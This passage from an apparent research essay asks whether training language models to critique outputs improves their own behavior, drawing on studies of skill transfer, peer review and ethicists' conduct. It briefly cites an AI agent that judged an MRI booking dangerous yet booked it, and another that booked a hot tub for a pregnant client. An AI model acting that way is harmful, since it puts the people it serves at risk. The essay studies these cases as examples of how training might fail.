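Pennington, Nicolich and Rahm (1995) tested the theory more strictly in *Transfer of Training Between Cognitive Subskills*. They simulated the evaluation and generation of LISP code, using rules like Anderson's, to predict how much practice at one task should help with the other. When they trained people on the tasks, substantially more skill transferred than the simulation predicted. In a final study, they traced the extra transfer to factual knowledge of the language, which people had gained through practice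 and could use for either task.

This result limits Anderson's theory but doesn't overturn it. As Anderson and colleagues point out, the participants were still better at the task they had practiced, as they had been in an earlier LISP experiment by Kessler. If models resemble people here, what a model learns about harm from critique training should carry over to its own outputs, but its fluency at writing critiques should not. That would help explain why Zhang and colleagues got so little from training on bare verdicts, which convey almost no facts.

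### When one-way habits form

Transfer may also depend on how long people practice. Anderson and colleagues had students memorize eight facts about when various sports took place, such as skydiving on Saturday at 5 p.m. and again on Monday at 4 p.m. The students then learned that each fact followed a rule. The second skydiving session always came two days later and one hour earlier than the first. They had to work out the time of one session from the time of the other.

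Such a rule can be used forwards or backwards, and at first the students had little trouble with either. Over four or five days of practice, they gradually became faster and more accurate in the direction they had practiced more. In an earlier version of the experiment, the difference between directions appeared after 40 or more trials with a rule. Anderson and colleagues think that beginners work from a remembered example or a stated rule, which they can use in either direction, and that a one-way habit later replaces these.

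On this account, early practice at judging should improve production the most, and later practice should mainly improve judging. The image model that Wang and colleagues rewarded for correct verdicts roughly followed this pattern, but its answers eventually got worse, when in theory they should only have stopped improving.

Taatgen's theory in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* allows more transfer. In it, people build skills from tiny operations, such as moving or comparing single pieces of information, that are the same for any subject matter. Practice combines these operations into larger units, which help with any task that needs them. Practicing one task could therefore help with another even if the two share no facts.

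Training can improve judging at the expense of doing. Lewis and Anderson taught people a game in which they moved between rooms, some of which led to dead ends. Some players found out immediately when they had made a wrong move, while others had to discover it by exploring further. Players with immediate feedback later chose more correct moves, but those who discovered their own mistakes were better at recognizing a dead end.

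Understanding a finished answer can also be a poor substitute for knowing how to write one. Pirolli and Anderson taught students about recursive functions (functions that call themselves). Students who learned how to structure these functions took 57 minutes to write four simple ones, while those who learned how a computer evaluates them, as most textbooks taught at the time, took 85. The study compared types of instruction rather than types of practice, but it suggests that a critique which explains only why an answer fails leaves out much of what a writer needs.

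### Does reviewing essays improve writing?

Reviewing and writing share more steps than evaluating and generating LISP code do. Patchan and Schunn (2015), in *Understanding the benefits of providing peer feedback*, list four steps that reviewers share with writers revising their own drafts: deciding what the task requires, noticing a problem, working out what kind of problem it is, and choosing a way to fix it. Anderson's theory predicts transfer between tasks that share steps, so it favors transfer between reviewing and writing.

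*To give is better than to receive* (Lundstrom and Baker, 2009) tested this with 91 students in nine classes at an intensive English institute. Over a semester, 45 "givers" practiced commenting on sample essays, for example by suggesting how to improve a thesis statement. The other 46, the "receivers", practiced rewriting the same essays in response to comments already in the margins. Before and after the course, all the students wrote an essay in 30 minutes, and trained raters scored it.

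Among high beginners, the givers' writing improved more than the receivers', both overall and in organization, development and cohesion. This is impressive because the receivers practiced producing improved text, which was closer to the final test than the comments the givers mostly wrote.

Among intermediate students, the difference was not significant. Lundstrom and Baker suspected that many of these students had already gained what they could from peer review, so they separately analyzed those taking their first English course in the United States. In that group, the givers improved more. But *How does giving comments in peer assessment affect students? (Part 3)*, a blog post about the study, objects that these students might have reviewed one another's work in their home countries.

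A larger problem is that Lundstrom and Baker compared whole classes. Only four of the nine classes were for beginners, two of givers and two of receivers, so one unusually good teacher could have produced much of the difference. Giving suggestions was also partly writing practice, because a student who proposes a better thesis statement has to write one.

In 2011, Cho and MacArthur avoided the problem with classes by randomly assigning 61 undergraduates to three groups. One group rated and commented on other students' papers, another only read the same papers, and a third did neither. All the students then wrote the same kind of paper on a different topic. The reviewers' papers were significantly better than those of both other groups. Because the topic was new, the reviewers can't simply have copied good material from the papers they had seen.

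Reading the papers was evidently not enough, but the readers may not have been trying to learn from them. Patchan and Schunn note that the readers were told to keep rereading until time ran out, so they probably read for meaning and passed over faults that didn't interfere with it. A group that looked for faults without writing comments would have shown whether writing the comments mattered.

Other studies that Patchan and Schunn review suggest that it does. Students who commented on their peers' work consistently outperformed students who only rated it, and rating was sometimes no better than no peer assessment at all. A student can give an essay three out of five based on a general impression, but to comment on it they must find a particular fault and describe it.

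This evidence doesn't show whether reviewers have to suggest a remedy to learn from commenting. Cho and MacArthur found that reviewers who identified more problems tended to write better papers, as did those who suggested more solutions. These are correlations, and good writers probably do more of both. In 2015, Patchan and Schunn listed as an open question whether describing a problem teaches the reviewer as much as offering a solution. Researchers who work on critique training face the same question when they decide whether to remove recommended answers from critiques.

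Double, McGrane and Hopfenbeck's 2020 meta-analysis of 54 studies found that peer assessment raised academic performance by an average of 0.31 standard deviations, more than twice the average effect of erroneous examples. Peer assessment also raised performance by 0.28 standard deviations more than teacher assessment did, but not significantly more than self-assessment. We can't tell from these figures how much students learn from judging, because in ordinary peer assessment they also receive comments on their own work.

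### What weaker reviewers miss

Reviewers can practice only on the problems they notice. Patchan and Schunn had students in a large psychology course review four papers each, and analyzed the comments of 186 of them. Weaker reviewers wrote as much as stronger ones, but more of it was praise. Stronger reviewers described more problems, offered more solutions and wrote more about the substance of the paper. They also found more problems in bad papers than in good ones, while weaker reviewers found about the same number in both. Patchan and Schunn did not measure whether anyone's writing improved, but the weaker reviewers got less practice at the steps reviewing shares with revising.

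Yet Lundstrom and Baker found the clearest benefit among beginners. Their students answered specific questions about each essay, so even a weak reviewer had to think about the thesis statement. Patchan and Schunn cite an experiment in which eight minutes of instruction led students to make more revisions to a text as a whole, instead of correcting only small errors. Weaker students may therefore learn from judging if someone tells them where to look, as they did when researchers highlighted the errors in probability problems.

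People also find it harder to see faults in their own writing, because they mentally correct the text as they read. That is a reason to have students practice on other people's essays. It may not apply to a language model, which has only the text and no memory of what it meant to write.

### A class on eating meat

Students who review essays usually want to write good ones. Moral judgment is different, because someone can correctly judge an act to be wrong and do it anyway.

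Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tested whether ethics teaching changes behavior in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or, as a control, giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and spent 50 minutes discussing the topic with a teaching assistant. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what students said about their diets.

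In the meat group, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 included meat before the class, and 45% did afterwards. In the control group, the figure was 52% both times. In the meat group, 43% of students agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group.

So brief moral instruction can affect what people do. But students still bought meat in almost half of these purchases, and the receipts don't show what they ate elsewhere. The researchers could not tell which part of the instruction had the effect. The students in the meat group also read an argument for a particular course of action, so they did more than practice judging. The class was closer to Claude's training on ethical advice, which included recommendations, than to training on critiques alone.

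### Do ethics professors behave better?

Practice at moral judgment does not seem to reliably improve conduct, even among people who do it for a living. In a 2014 survey, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments on eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood and answering students' emails. They checked some of the answers against records or direct tests. The ethicists did not behave clearly better on any of the eight.

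The contrast between opinion and behavior was again sharpest for eating meat. About 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But the groups differed much less in what they ate. 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors outside philosophy.

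In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel found that academic libraries were missing more of their specialized ethics books than comparable philosophy books on other subjects. This is weak evidence about ethicists because nobody knows who took the books. The survey is also limited because people were not randomly assigned to become ethicists, and those who did might have behaved worse without their training. Still, many years of practice at judging conduct produced no obvious advantage.

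These findings need not conflict with the classroom experiment. Many of the students may never have considered the argument against eating meat, so the class could change their minds. The professors had known the arguments for years, so a lack of arguments doesn't explain why some of them still ate meat.

### Missing skill and missing motive

A beginner who writes a muddled essay lacks a skill, and reviewing other essays can help teach it. A professor who condemns eating meat and then orders a steak knows how to order something else but lacks a strong enough motive to do so. More practice at criticizing diets would not obviously provide that motive.

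This distinction matters for harmful outputs such as the fake bank message. An honest employee might write a payment reminder with an alarming deadline without realizing that it pressures customers the way a scam does. Learning to criticize such messages would help that employee. A fraudster already knows the deadline is false, and would instead learn from the same lessons which features of a scam make people suspicious.

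The distinction can apply to a language model even if it has no desires. Its nearest equivalent to a motive is a tendency learned in training, such as finishing whatever task a user sets or producing answers that score well. Some harmful outputs come from a lack of skill, as when an agent books a hot tub for a pregnant client without noticing the danger, and critique training might help there. The agent that called an MRI scan dangerous and then booked it had already produced the right critique. It needed training to stop when it noticed the danger.

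The mathematics experiments mostly concern skill, because a model that gets a problem wrong usually can't solve it reliably. In safety, the model can often write the better answer easily, so gains in mathematics don't reliably predict gains in safety. Learning from critiques might help less in safety, because there is little skill left to teach, or more, because a small change in what the model tends to write would be enough.

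### Where people and models differ

In people, skill and motive are fairly separate. Teaching a fraudster to spot scams doesn't make the fraudster honest. In a language model, the same training can change both. If training on bad advice can strengthen a malicious character, as the OpenAI team thinks, training on thousands of critiques condemning fraud might strengthen a character that condemns fraud and also declines to commit it. In that case, the example of ethics professors understates what critique training can do.

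Other differences suggest that the essay studies overstate how much models would gain from learning to critique. Students know why they are reviewing essays, and when they write their own, they can deliberately recall what annoyed them in someone else's introduction. A model carries over only the changes that training made to its parameters.

Pennington and colleagues attributed transfer between reading and writing code to facts that people can use flexibly. Models may also use facts less flexibly than people do. Davidson and colleagues trained models to produce a replacement for an old fact, but the models still accepted the old fact as true. We would expect a person who had properly understood the correction to stop accepting the old fact.

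Reviewing also doesn't make people forget how to write. Lundstrom and Baker's students practiced giving feedback for a semester, and at worst, some gained no more than the comparison group. But critique training on mathematics made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct much worse at following instructions.
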